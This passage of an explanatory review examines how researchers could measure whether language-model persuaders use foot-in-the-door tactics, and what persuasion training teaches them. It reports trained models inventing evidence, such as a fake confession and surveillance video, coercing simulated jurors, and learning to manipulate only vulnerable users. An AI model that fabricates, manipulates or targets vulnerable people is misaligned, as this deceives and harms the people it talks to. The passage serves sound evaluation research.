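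Several experiments come close to measuring how often models use the tactic unasked, but none gives a rate. Their designs still show what a proper check would need.

### What to tell the model

The river charity could instruct its chatbot in several ways, and the same number of small requests would mean something different in each case.

| What the charity gives the chatbot | Example | What its small requests show |
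|---|---|---|
| No persuasive goal | "Answer visitors' questions about the river." | How often they occur in ordinary conversation |
| A goal only | "Get visitors to give five euros a month." | Spontaneous use, after subtracting the ordinary rate |
| A goal and a list of tactics | The same goal, followed by ten persuasion strategies | What the model picks from a list |
| A goal and one tactic | "Get a small yes before you mention money." | Whether the model can follow the instruction |

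A charity's chatbot might mention a petition to anyone who asks about water quality, so a single transcript can't show whether the petition was a tactic. Researchers can find out by comparing the chatbot's behavior with and without a goal. Suppose it mentions the petition in 20% of conversations when its only job is to answer questions, and in 60% when its goal is to raise donations. The goal then accounts for the difference of 40 percentage points.

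Listing tactics for a model gives it a cue to use them. In the simulated fundraising conversations by Nozue and colleagues, foot-in-the-door was counted only for persuaders given a list that named it.

The combined strategy in the petition experiments has the same drawback, because its instructions described commitment escalation. It would still be useful to know how often the models chose that tactic. In their main results, Hackenburg and colleagues report only how participants said they felt, and participants in the combined-strategy group gave high ratings for nearly every strategy. Their data are public, so anyone could count the commitment steps if the files include the transcripts.

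The wording of the goal can also change how a model behaves. Liu and colleagues found that models used more unethical strategies when the persuader stood to gain from success or was under pressure, such as from a deadline or a penalty. A chatbot might therefore behave differently if its instructions say the charity will close unless donations rise. An evaluator should test several wordings, including the one the operator uses.

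Experimenters also have to decide whether the model may reveal its goal to the listener. A model that must hide its goal of getting a donation can't open by asking for one, and a small question is an obvious way to start instead. Secrecy may therefore produce small requests that the model wouldn't otherwise make. Testing the same goal with and without secrecy would show how much of the sequence of requests comes from the secrecy.

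### Leaving room for a sequence

Foot-in-the-door requires the person to answer one request before the model makes the next, so a test that allows the model only one message can't detect the tactic, even if the model would use it in a longer conversation.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, gave models either one or three rounds to move a simulated listener along a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. With three rounds, a model gets only two replies before its last message, yet the best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener by an average of 1.27 points, compared with 0.23 in one round. Extra rounds also let a model add arguments and answer the listener's questions, so the larger shift isn't evidence that small agreements caused it.

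The models in that experiment tried to win support for claims, such as that governments should not ban smartphones and social media for children under 16. A persuader with that goal can lead up to the claim through a series of milder opinions, but it has no reason to ask for a signature and then a donation. A test that targets only beliefs can therefore reveal a yes-set, but it is unlikely to reveal requests for a small act before a larger one.

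A test's rules for ending a conversation can also accidentally prevent the tactic. In PersuSafety, the test by Liu and colleagues, models pursued 472 unethical goals, such as financial scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. The persuader had to flag each request with a marker, and a simulated listener accepted or rejected it. The conversation ended at the first acceptance or after 15 turns. If the listener accepted a small flagged request, the persuader could not follow it with a larger one. After a refusal, the persuader could make a smaller request, so door-in-the-face was still possible.

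The persuader could still collect small agreements by asking questions it didn't flag. But PersuSafety also leaves out charitable requests, for which the human evidence on foot-in-the-door is strongest, because Liu and colleagues found that listeners could accept them too easily for the persuader to need a strategy.

| Experiment | Listener | Length | What the model sought | Room for small requests before a larger one |
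|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You | Simulated | 1 or 3 rounds | Support for a claim | Almost none |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated | Up to 15 turns | Acceptance of a request | Only through unflagged questions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | People | At least 5 exchanges | A belief or preference | Opinions only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People | 2 to 10 turns | A signature | Yes |

The petition experiments had the most suitable task, with a real action at the end. They would have measured spontaneous use of the tactic if they had included another group of models told only to get a signature.

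### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing a model given only a goal. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people on public policy, investment and health supplements in the UK, the US and India. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a riskier fund.

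Under explicit steering, the model received instructions to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, it received the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, but no mention of the cues. The second condition is close to giving the model only a goal, although the ban on deception may affect its choice of tactics. A model told not to lie might rely more on small agreements, which don't require lying, or become more cautious overall.

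A second model then checked every reply in the public-policy conversations for eight cues.

| Cue | What the persuader does |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that they have acted badly, or would by doing nothing |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates dangers or invents them |
| Othering and maligning | Sets "us" against "them", or blames a person or group unfairly |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in other people or in institutions such as the news media |
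| Doubt in one's perception | Questions someone's perspective, abilities or memory |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to follow other people's norms |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses for a decision by stressing a short deadline or limited supply |

Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so it used some cues without being told to, but less than a third as often. The most common cues in both conditions were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

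None of the eight cues covers commitment escalation. The river charity's chatbot didn't threaten Ana, set a deadline or promise her anything, so an accurate judge would find no cue in any of its replies. If Ana had refused and the chatbot had reproached her, the judge might have found an appeal to guilt. The 8.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Gemini built up to its goal through small agreements.

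Another problem is that the rate is per reply. A cue fits into one reply, but a sequence of requests runs through several, so a rate for commitment escalation has to count conversations. The two rates can differ a lot. If every conversation contained five replies from the model and 8.8% of all replies had a cue, the share of conversations with at least one cue could be as low as 8.8%, if every reply in the affected conversations had one, or as high as 44%, if no conversation had more than one.

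### How much the listener changes the count

Akbulut and colleagues repeated the count with language models playing the participants. They also added a group in which the persuader's instructions were only to help the participant decide.

| Instructions | Replies with a cue, human listeners | Replies with a cue, simulated listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |
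| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The rates more than doubled with simulated listeners. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. The researchers may also have given the model harsher instructions, since they could let it act more adversarially when no real person was involved. Either way, a rate measured on simulated listeners is a poor estimate of what real people would encounter.

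Simulated listeners are still useful for comparing instructions, as long as everything else stays the same. Here, the cue rate was almost twelve times as high under non-explicit steering as when the model was only helping the participant decide. Giving a model a side to argue for may therefore be enough to change its behaviour, even when the instructions don't mention tactics.

The listener's character matters even more for commitment escalation, because a model doesn't need small steps if the listener accepts the first request and can't get far if the listener refuses everything. Akbulut and colleagues varied how much their simulated participants knew and how strongly they resisted. A check for small requests should vary both and include listeners who agree to small things but hesitate over money.

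### More cues did not reliably bring more success

It would be convenient if counting a tactic also showed how much influence it had. The public-policy studies suggest otherwise. After the conversation, the researchers asked participants whether they would sign a petition, and then whether they would donate part of a bonus of about three dollars. (The petitions and organisations were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.)

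| Group | Replies with a cue | Agreed to sign | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, no chatbot | Not applicable | 33.6% | 12.1% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 38.8% | 14.6% |
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 40.3% | 14.7% |

Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues but barely changed how many people signed. The 95% interval for the difference in signing between the two chatbot groups runs from about −2.4 to 5.5 percentage points, so the extra cues may have helped slightly or not at all.

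Even the gain over the cards may have come from the chatbot changing more people's opinions, rather than making them readier to act. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers measured signatures on the model's side, so each person the model won over became a potential signer for that side.

Akbulut and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering on six beliefs and six actions across all three subjects. Explicit steering did significantly better on three of the twelve outcomes, all beliefs about investments or supplements. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know whether more cues caused those differences.

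The researchers also checked whether people who received particular cues were more likely to change their minds. Othering and doubt about one's environment correlated with more belief change, while appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The causation could also be reversed. If a model appeals to guilt when someone resists, such appeals will be most common in conversations where persuasion was already failing.

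For small agreements, the bias probably goes the other way, because people who already like the river charity are more likely both to say yes to its early questions and to donate.

### The order of requests after the conversation

The order of questions in the policy studies looks a lot like foot-in-the-door. Participants stated their opinion, then said whether they would sign a petition. Those who agreed to sign then said whether they felt strongly enough to write a short statement of support. The request for money came last. Akbulut and colleagues describe these tasks as progressively testing people's willingness to act, but each task may also have influenced how people responded to the next.

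All three groups went through the same steps, so comparing them is still fair, but the donation rates don't show how many people would have given if the request for money had come first. The petition may have raised donations by creating a commitment, or lowered them by making people feel they had done enough.

The order could also mix the model's direct effect on donations with the petition's effect. Explicit steering raised signing by 6.7 percentage points over the group that read cards. If signing made a person 10 points more likely to donate, the extra signers would raise the donation rate by about 0.7 points, roughly a quarter of the 2.6-point gain. That gain is uncertain, because neither chatbot group donated significantly more than the card group.

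Researchers could solve this by randomly assigning half the participants to receive the donation request before the petition. The 3,603 people in the policy studies would have been enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3 points in donations between the two orders. Randomising the order would also have provided a modern test of foot-in-the-door itself, at almost no extra cost.

### Strategy counts that miss the tactic

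Cheng and You counted strategies in conversations where models had to persuade, using a language model to identify the top three in the persuaders' messages. For smaller and larger models alike, the most common were evidence (giving facts), credibility (citing trustworthy sources) and impact (describing consequences).

Their categories, which come from a 2021 classification by Jiaao Chen and Diyi Yang, include one called "commitment", meaning the persuader's own commitment rather than the listener's. It covers a fundraiser who says "I give five euros a month myself", but not one who gets Ana to promise five euros. Even a very low figure for this label therefore wouldn't show that models avoid seeking small agreements from listeners.

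Because the count was limited to the three most prominent strategies, it could also miss a tactic that a model used in every conversation, such as asking for a small agreement. Models had at most three rounds to win support for claims, so evidence was the natural thing to offer. The result is a fair description of how models argue, but a poor guide to what they would do to get a donation.

PersuSafety doesn't show how often models use foot-in-the-door either, because the tactic isn't on its list of unethical strategies. Liu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each conversation from 0 to 2 for every strategy on the list, where 2 meant clear evidence of use.

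The results do show how readily models use other tactics. Most of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, did not consistently refuse harmful tasks. Mistral-7B accepted most of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the majority. But Claude used unethical strategies heavily in the tasks it accepted. Liu and colleagues scored each model only on the tasks it hadn't refused, so Claude's score comes from a smaller and probably unusual set of tasks and is hard to compare with Mistral's.

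Liu and colleagues also gave the simulated listeners personalities, such as anxious, gullible or conflict-averse. When the persuader could see the listener's weaknesses, it tailored its unethical tactics to them, even when its goal was neutral. Such a model might seek small agreements mainly from people who find it hard to say no. An average over all listeners would hide that, so evaluators should report how often the model uses the tactic with each personality type.

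### A check that would produce a rate

To measure how often a model uses these tactics, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a sequence before reading any transcripts. A reasonable rule for foot-in-the-door is that the model makes a small request, the listener agrees, and the model then makes a larger request that serves its goal. Commitment escalation would need at least two such agreements, each more specific than the last. If a chatbot asks for money first and mentions a petition only after the listener refuses, the petition is a fallback and shouldn't count.

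These rules still include some sequences that aren't attempts to persuade, so the evaluator needs the group without a persuasive goal. The evaluator can also change the goal and see whether the small requests change with it. Suppose the charity wants volunteers for a Saturday clean-up instead of donations. A chatbot that builds up to its goal might now ask Ana whether she is free at weekends and drop the question about whether five euros is fair. If it asks the same questions whatever the goal, they are probably part of how it normally talks about rivers.

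It also helps to record attempts separately from completed sequences, because completion depends on the listener as well as the model's behaviour. A chatbot might ask for a small agreement in 50 of 100 conversations but get one in only 20 because the other 30 listeners ignore the question.

The number of conversations depends on how rare the tactic is. To measure a rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 380 conversations. If the tactic never appears, there is a simple approximation for the highest rate that is still plausible:

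upper limit of the 95% interval ≈ 3 ÷ number of conversations

If the tactic appears in none of 300 conversations, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A charity's chatbot that talks to 100,000 people a year could therefore be using the tactic on as many as 1,000 of them. This calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble the chatbot's real ones, so 300 conversations with the same simulated visitor would provide much weaker evidence.

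The result applies only to the model and instructions the evaluator tested. The charity should repeat the check whenever it changes either one, because even a short added instruction about meeting a fundraising target could change how the chatbot asks for donations.

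## What training for influence teaches a persuader

Training a language model to persuade makes it more persuasive, and can also teach it to invent evidence. It is less clear whether such training teaches foot-in-the-door tactics. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which the trained model asked about the listener's worries and then pressed for a decision, but there is no evidence that its requests grew from small to large.

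### Rewarding the result or each turn

Suppose the river charity trains its chatbot by reinforcement learning on simulated visitors. It could use an outcome reward, which depends only on how the conversation ends:

outcome reward = listener's final belief − listener's initial belief

If the goal is an action such as donating, the outcome reward can simply be a fixed number of points for a yes. The charity could also add a process reward, which scores every turn:

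process reward for a turn = belief after the turn − belief before it

With only an outcome reward, every message in a successful conversation gets the same credit. If Ana donates, training reinforces both the petition and the water reading, even if neither influenced her. These errors average out over many conversations, but a weak tactic takes a long time to stand out.

Suppose the petition raises the donation rate from 50% to 52%, and training compares one conversation that includes it with one that doesn't. Only the conversation with the petition ends in a donation in 26% of such pairs (0.52 × 0.50), and only the other one does in 24% (0.48 × 0.50). The remaining pairs end the same way and provide no training signal. If an invented pollution scandal raised the donation rate to 90%, it would win 45% of its comparisons and lose 5%. The model would quickly learn to use the scandal, but would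 learn to use the petition slowly, if at all. Foot-in-the-door probably has a small effect within a single conversation, so an outcome reward is a poor way to discover it.

### How PROBE-RPO scores a conversation

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of reward in a training method called PROBE-RPO. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade a larger one, Qwen3-14B, which played listeners with hidden worries and motives. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol he helped develop.

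After each of the listener's replies, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions about whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. Each question's score is the listener model's probability of answering "yes" minus its probability of answering "no". The average of the three scores, B, measures the listener's receptiveness and runs from −1 to 1. The software then deletes the copy, so the persuader never sees the questions.

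The process reward for turn t is half the change in receptiveness:

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) ÷ 2

When the rewards for a conversation of T turns are added up, every value of B between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = (B_T − B_0) ÷ 2

A persuader that moves a listener from −0.4 to 0.6 receives a process reward of (0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If it takes five steps of 0.2 instead of one jump, it receives 0.1 five times, which adds up to the same total, so the process reward doesn't itself favor small steps. The persuader also can't collect extra reward by annoying the listener and winning them back, because the loss cancels the later gain.

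The full reward has two more parts, both given at the end of the conversation.

| Part of the reward | What it depends on | Range over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward, multiplied by a weight of 0.5 | Change in receptiveness | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Decision | +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision, −3 for rejection | −3 to 3 |
| Strategy score | A judge model's rating of how well the persuader asks about concerns, addresses them and adapts | −2 to 2 |

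With the weight of 0.5, moving the listener from −0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.25 to the total. Turning a conditional acceptance into a full one adds 2, eight times as much. The persuader therefore has a strong incentive to get a decision, regardless of how the listener feels along the way.

### What the group comparison adds

Training doesn't use these totals directly. The persuader makes four attempts at each scenario, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. The two rewards given at the end count equally for every turn of an attempt. The process reward is more specific:

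process credit for turn t = (0.5 × r_t − m) + (0.5 × r_{t+1} − m) + … + (0.5 × r_T − m)

Here m is the average weighted process reward per turn across all four attempts.

Because the sum includes later turns, a message can get credit for gains in those turns. If the chatbot asks Ana to sign a petition and her receptiveness does not rise until two turns later, the request still gets part of the credit. PROBE-RPO could in principle learn to make preparatory requests this way, provided that they lead to later gains.

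Subtracting m penalizes long sequences. Suppose a group has only two attempts, and both move the listener from −0.4 to 0.6, one in a single turn and the other in five. Each attempt has a total weighted process reward of 0.25, so the average over all six turns is 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083. The opening message of the quick attempt gets 0.25 − 0.083 = 0.167, and the opening message of the slow attempt gets 0.25 − 5 × 0.083 = −0.167. The quick attempt gets more credit despite the equal total rewards whenever the average gain per turn is positive, as it normally is for a persuader that is making progress.

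A persuader could still learn to seek a series of small agreements if doing so produced more acceptances, because the reward for the decision is so much larger. But the reward doesn't favour small steps in themselves, and the group comparison slightly favours skipping them.

### What the trained persuader achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on 120 new scenarios. They compared it with versions trained on only some of the rewards and with models given the same instructions but no persuasion training.

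| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE-RPO (all three rewards) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 5.7 |
| Decision and strategy rewards | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% | 7.1 |
| Decision reward only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% | 7.7 |
| Process reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructions only | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% | 6.7 |
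| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% | 8.1 |

Training mainly led more conversations to reach a decision. Before training, about two thirds ended without one, and PROBE-RPO cut this to about a sixth. Rejections also rose a little. The persuader trained on the process reward alone left many listeners favourable but uncommitted, presumably because its reward did not depend on getting an answer.

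The process reward helped partly because training works by comparing attempts at the same scenario, and their final scores are often identical. Without the process reward, all four attempts got the same final score in 21% of groups. With it, this happened in only about 10% of groups, and in most of those the model could still learn from differences in receptiveness.

PROBE-RPO's lead of 16.7 percentage points over the strongest partial version is uncertain. With 120 scenarios, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 29 points. The partial version's score also rose from 21.7% after 60 training steps to 35.8% after 80, a change almost as large as the lead. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of the difference comes from the process reward.

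When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward from 0.5 to 1, the best full-acceptance rate fell to 30.0%. Receptiveness differs little between full and conditional acceptance, so a persuader that focuses on it gains little by settling the last objection.

### Whether it learned foot-in-the-door

About 80% of the trained persuader's opening messages contain an open question about the listener's concerns. These questions then become rarer, while practical details and requests for commitment become more common, peaking in the middle of the conversation. A reader looking for commitment escalation could easily see it in this sequence, since it moves from easy questions to a firm request.

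But an open question such as "What worries you about this?" isn't a request for agreement, and the answer may well be an objection. Answering it is at most a small favour, like answering the soap questions in the 1966 telephone experiment. The label for commitment requests covers any request for a decision, an agreement or a next step, whatever its size, so a persuader that asked Ana for five euros three times would produce the same curve as one that asked for a signature, then one euro, then five.

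Much of the order also comes from the set-up. Every persuader's instructions advised it to "Diagnose first" and told it to justify a request before making it. The strategy score also rewarded open questions about the listener's concerns. Liu and colleagues say the persuader learned to diagnose before acting without explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation, which is hard to accept given that advice. Training may have taught the model to follow the advice better, but the model did not have to discover the order by itself.

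The simulated listener pushes the conversation in the same direction, because it checks whether the persuader has made a concrete request and can't accept without one. Every successful persuader must therefore make a request at some point. The peak in the middle may occur because acceptance ends the conversation. The later turns come only from conversations with listeners who were still undecided, and the persuader may have been answering their objections.

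A conditional yes looks more like a first step, because the persuader then has about two more turns to get a full yes. Ana might agree to give the river charity five euros a month if it confirms that she can cancel at any time. Once the chatbot shows her the cancellation terms, she accepts. The chatbot has only removed a doubt, and the donation hasn't grown, so this isn't foot-in-the-door.

Full acceptance also ends the conversation, so the persuader can't win full agreement to a small proposal and then introduce a larger one. It could still seek informal agreements along the way, and some scenarios suggest a series of goals. In one, the chief medical officer is supposed to get the doctor's written approval for the new protocol and have him help train his unit. If a transcript showed those two requests in that order, the sequence could have come from the scenario rather than from training.

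Liu and colleagues labelled 5,108 of the persuaders' messages by type and compared the types with what followed. Messages that spelled out who would do what, and when, were associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of acceptance but with the smallest gains in receptiveness. Open questions were associated with the largest gains in receptiveness but had no clear link to acceptance. These are correlations, and practical details may come up when a listener is already close to agreeing. Still, the correlations offer little support for the idea that the opening questions led listeners to accept in the end.

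Receptiveness can rise in sudden jumps rather than gradually. In one successful conversation, a laboratory manager wants a senior researcher to repeat an experiment before publishing it. His first two messages barely change her receptiveness. It jumps when he proposes a concrete 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and rises again when he leaves the terms to her. Those two turns account for almost all of the change. This pattern is fairly typical of the measure, since about 83% of the individual question scores were within 0.05 of −1 or 1. When a listener moves from a firm no to a firm yes, there are few intermediate states for small agreements to build on.

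Researchers could use the existing transcripts to better test whether training makes a persuader more likely to use foot-in-the-door. They could record the size of each request and whether the listener agreed, then count how often the persuader followed an agreement with a larger request. If the trained persuader did this much more often than the untrained one, training would have had that effect. To find out whether the tactic helped, they would need to train a second persuader that isn't allowed to make smaller requests first.

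### When belief is all that counts

Wei and colleagues used a simpler reward and got a much clearer result. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey, then tested them on another 100. Each game had three rounds. In each round, the prosecutor presented an argument based on a list of evidence, and a simulated juror then gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. Some jurors began at 50%, and stubborn ones began at 10%. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the total change in that probability:

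reward = belief after round 3 − initial belief

Training made the prosecutors very persuasive. Qwen3-4B raised stubborn jurors' belief by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after, and Qwen3-8B went from 0.37 to the same level. A stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.90, so both trained models came close to the limit.

The trained models persuaded jurors largely by inventing and distorting evidence. Against stubborn jurors, they made up about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The strategies that grew most were false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, and belief coercion, in which the prosecutor tells the juror what to conclude or how probable guilt now is. Fabrication also increased when the researchers tested the models as house sellers and nutritionists, roles the models had not trained for.

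In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the model trained as a prosecutor was instructed to "Be honest about what you present," but it told the juror about a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed because the archive of trials ends in 1913.

Some of these inventions may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were accurate facts about the case. Models with more training were worse at recognising a given set of false claims. They also did worse when answering as prosecutor than when assessing the claim separately. Training seems to have made the models less able to tell what was in the evidence, as well as less restrained about inventing claims.

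The result provides very little evidence about foot-in-the-door. Wei and colleagues compared strategy use with the juror's final belief across 8,800 games, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions, to see which strategies the reward favoured. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher belief in guilt. Acceptable strategies such as logical appeals and anchoring (setting a first figure or fact as the reference point) also had positive associations. Even a strong association for foot-in-the-door would be hard to interpret, because a prosecutor has no natural small request to make before asking for a conviction. At most, the prosecutor could get the juror to agree to minor points first, which is closer to a yes-set.

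### Why a penalty can miss the tactic

Wei and colleagues then tried to make the prosecutors more honest. Their most effective method was to subtract points for misaligned strategies:

reward = change in belief + formatting bonus − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

Foot-in-the-door isn't on their misaligned list, so using it carries no penalty. Suppose an invented witness would raise a juror's belief by 0.20, while first getting agreement on a minor point would raise it by 0.05. The penalty reduces the reward for the invented witness to 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, but the reward for the small agreement stays at 0.05. If small agreements work at all on the simulated juror, the penalty therefore makes them relatively more attractive. This is a prediction from the formula, and testing it would require counting how often the persuader uses the tactic before and after training.

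The penalty also applies only once per game to each kind of strategy, so it is 0.3 whether a model invents one witness or ten. This might help explain why penalties reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, although false claims could also be harder to avoid for other reasons.

| What the researchers did | When they measured it | Reduction in misaligned strategies per game, Qwen3-4B | Reduction, Qwen3-8B |
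|---|---|---|---|
| Defined the allowed and forbidden strategies in the instructions | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Also trained the model on its own honest examples | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Also trained it on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini instead | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Used the definitions and the penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
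| Used the definitions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Definitions and honest examples had little lasting effect on their own. Once reinforcement learning rewarded only belief change, the models soon returned to forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat more honest. In some cases, a model listed a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning but still used it in its argument.

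The penalty worked better but made the models less persuasive. Qwen3-4B's effect on the juror's belief grew by 27.3% during training with the definitions and penalty, and by 31.0% when it had also learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples. For Qwen3-8B, the increases were 26.0% and 48.5%. In the original runs, which had neither the definitions nor the penalty, the effect grew by about 76% and 132%.

Teaching the models to recognise fabricated claims was less useful. They became almost perfect at it, but used misaligned strategies about as often as before. Being able to identify a false claim evidently doesn't stop a model from making one when it is rewarded for doing so.

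A developer could try to discourage manipulative small requests by adding foot-in-the-door to the penalised list, but this would also punish harmless uses, such as the doctor's ten-minute walk. It would be better to penalise sequences that hide the final request and give no reason for each step except that the person agreed to an earlier one. These sequences are harder to score automatically, because a judge model has to follow the reasons across several turns.

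### Whether rewarding influence favours truth

One argument is that rewarding influence should teach honesty, because accurate information is often persuasive and a persuader caught lying loses the listener's trust. The opposing argument is that the reward depends only on what the listener ends up believing or doing, so training will favour a falsehood if it works better.

The strongest evidence for the optimistic view comes from debates between models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers increased persuasiveness mostly by selecting the most persuasive of several drafts, not by training the debaters with reinforcement learning.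 Unlike Ana's chatbot, the debaters also had an opponent who could expose a weak argument.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval they could win that way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. Safety training and judge models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. A model that learned to use step-by-step commitment tactics only on vulnerable users would pass most checks that average results over all users.

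*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that misaligned behaviour also appeared consistently when models were optimised for success in competitive markets, including sales and elections. A commercial setting resembles a donation page more than a courtroom does, and the finding suggests that the result in the Old Bailey games isn't limited to prosecutors.

Whether the listener can check a claim probably matters most. The simulated juror in the Old Bailey games was unusually easy to deceive, because it had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true and it couldn't see the evidence list. A juror with the list might have rejected the invented confession, and then inventing it would have brought no reward. The experiment shows that models will learn to fabricate when fabrication is rewarded, but it exaggerates how well fabrication would work on a suspicious listener.

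A persuader who chooses what to reveal can influence even a listener who never believes a lie. Cheng and You based their training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of this problem that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. Suppose the river is unsafe on 30% of weekends, and Ana donates only when she thinks the chance that it is unsafe is at least 50%. If the chatbot always gives her the full reading, she donates on 30% of weekends. Now suppose it instead shows an amber flag on every unsafe weekend and on three sevenths of the safe ones. The flag appears on 0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7 = 60% of weekends, and the river is unsafe on half of those. Even if Ana knows this rule and reasons perfectly, she donates whenever she sees the flag, which is twice as often as with full information.

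Cheng and You rewarded models for moving the listener's stance in the desired direction, whether or not the claim was true. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, became much more persuasive, with results comparable to those of much larger models. Their theory describes influence through selective disclosure, so such a reward can teach a model to choose which information to reveal as well as to lie.

Most of this dispute does not apply to foot-in-the-door, because the tactic needs no false claim. A listener who checks every fact would catch the invented confession but would find nothing to check in "Would you sign our petition?" Making listeners more sceptical during training could therefore teach a persuader to be more accurate without teaching it to be open about the larger requests that will follow.

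### From simulated listeners to people

None of these training experiments tested the trained persuader on people, but Liu and colleagues did test theirs on two models that had not served as listeners during training. On 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from 51.7% of listeners played by Qwen3-14B, 75.0% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better than the untrained persuaders with all three, so its improvement was not limited to one listener model.

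All three listener models followed the same rules: state their concerns plainly, treat vague promises as worthless, and end the conversation if the persuader kept repeating the same points. Liu and colleagues based these rules on psychological research but chose the details themselves. A persuader trained against these listeners learns to satisfy the rules, but people don't follow them as consistently. Many people keep their real objection to themselves, or say "I'll think about it" when they mean no.

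The rulebook requires the simulated listener to resist pressure, but its general instructions contain no rule about staying consistent with earlier agreements. This omission matters for commitment tactics because, if small agreements do influence the listener, that influence comes from habits the underlying model picked up from text. Those habits could be stronger or weaker than the human tendency to stay consistent. Jordan found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) that the effect of earlier turns on a model's response to a request differs by model family.

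Among listeners played by Qwen3-14B, those torn between two motives were by far the hardest to persuade, and only 12.5% accepted in full. When GPT-5.6 Luna played the same kind of listener, 62.5% did. The groups were small, but a developer who had seen only the first figure might have mistaken a peculiarity of one model for a fact about ambivalent people.

To check their simulated listener, Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 conversations and assess the listener's decisions after each round. The readers judged that its beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This is some evidence that the listener responds realistically to arguments, but it doesn't show that the readers would have reacted the same way themselves. People are often poor at predicting how they would respond to a salesperson.

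Some lessons from simulation should transfer to real people better than others. An invented fact can mislead anyone who has no way to check it, whatever their personality, so the fabrication Wei and colleagues observed is a realistic concern. A commitment sequence depends much more on how the listener feels about being asked again. If a simulated listener tolerates repeated requests better than people do, training could teach a persuader a series of requests that drives real visitors away.

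An operator can avoid this problem by training on real conversations. If the river charity rewarded its chatbot for actual donations, the chatbot would learn from how visitors respond, including how often they leave. But it would need a great many conversations. Even a controlled experiment can need thousands of people per group to detect a 2-point gain, and ordinary training is far noisier. A small charity's chatbot is therefore unlikely to learn a weak commitment tactic from its own results, though the chatbot of a company with millions of conversations might.

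## How to detect the tactic in conversations

A reviewer looking for commitment steps in a transcript has to judge the whole sequence of messages, because each message can look harmless on its own. For example, a chatbot might ask whether litter bothers someone simply to find out. The question is a first step only if a larger request later builds on the answer.

Operators can't rely on users to detect the tactic themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), when a shopping chatbot concealed its aim, only 9.5% of participants could identify the products it had promoted. Noticing a sequence of requests while taking part in it is probably at least as hard.

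### A coding scheme for sequences

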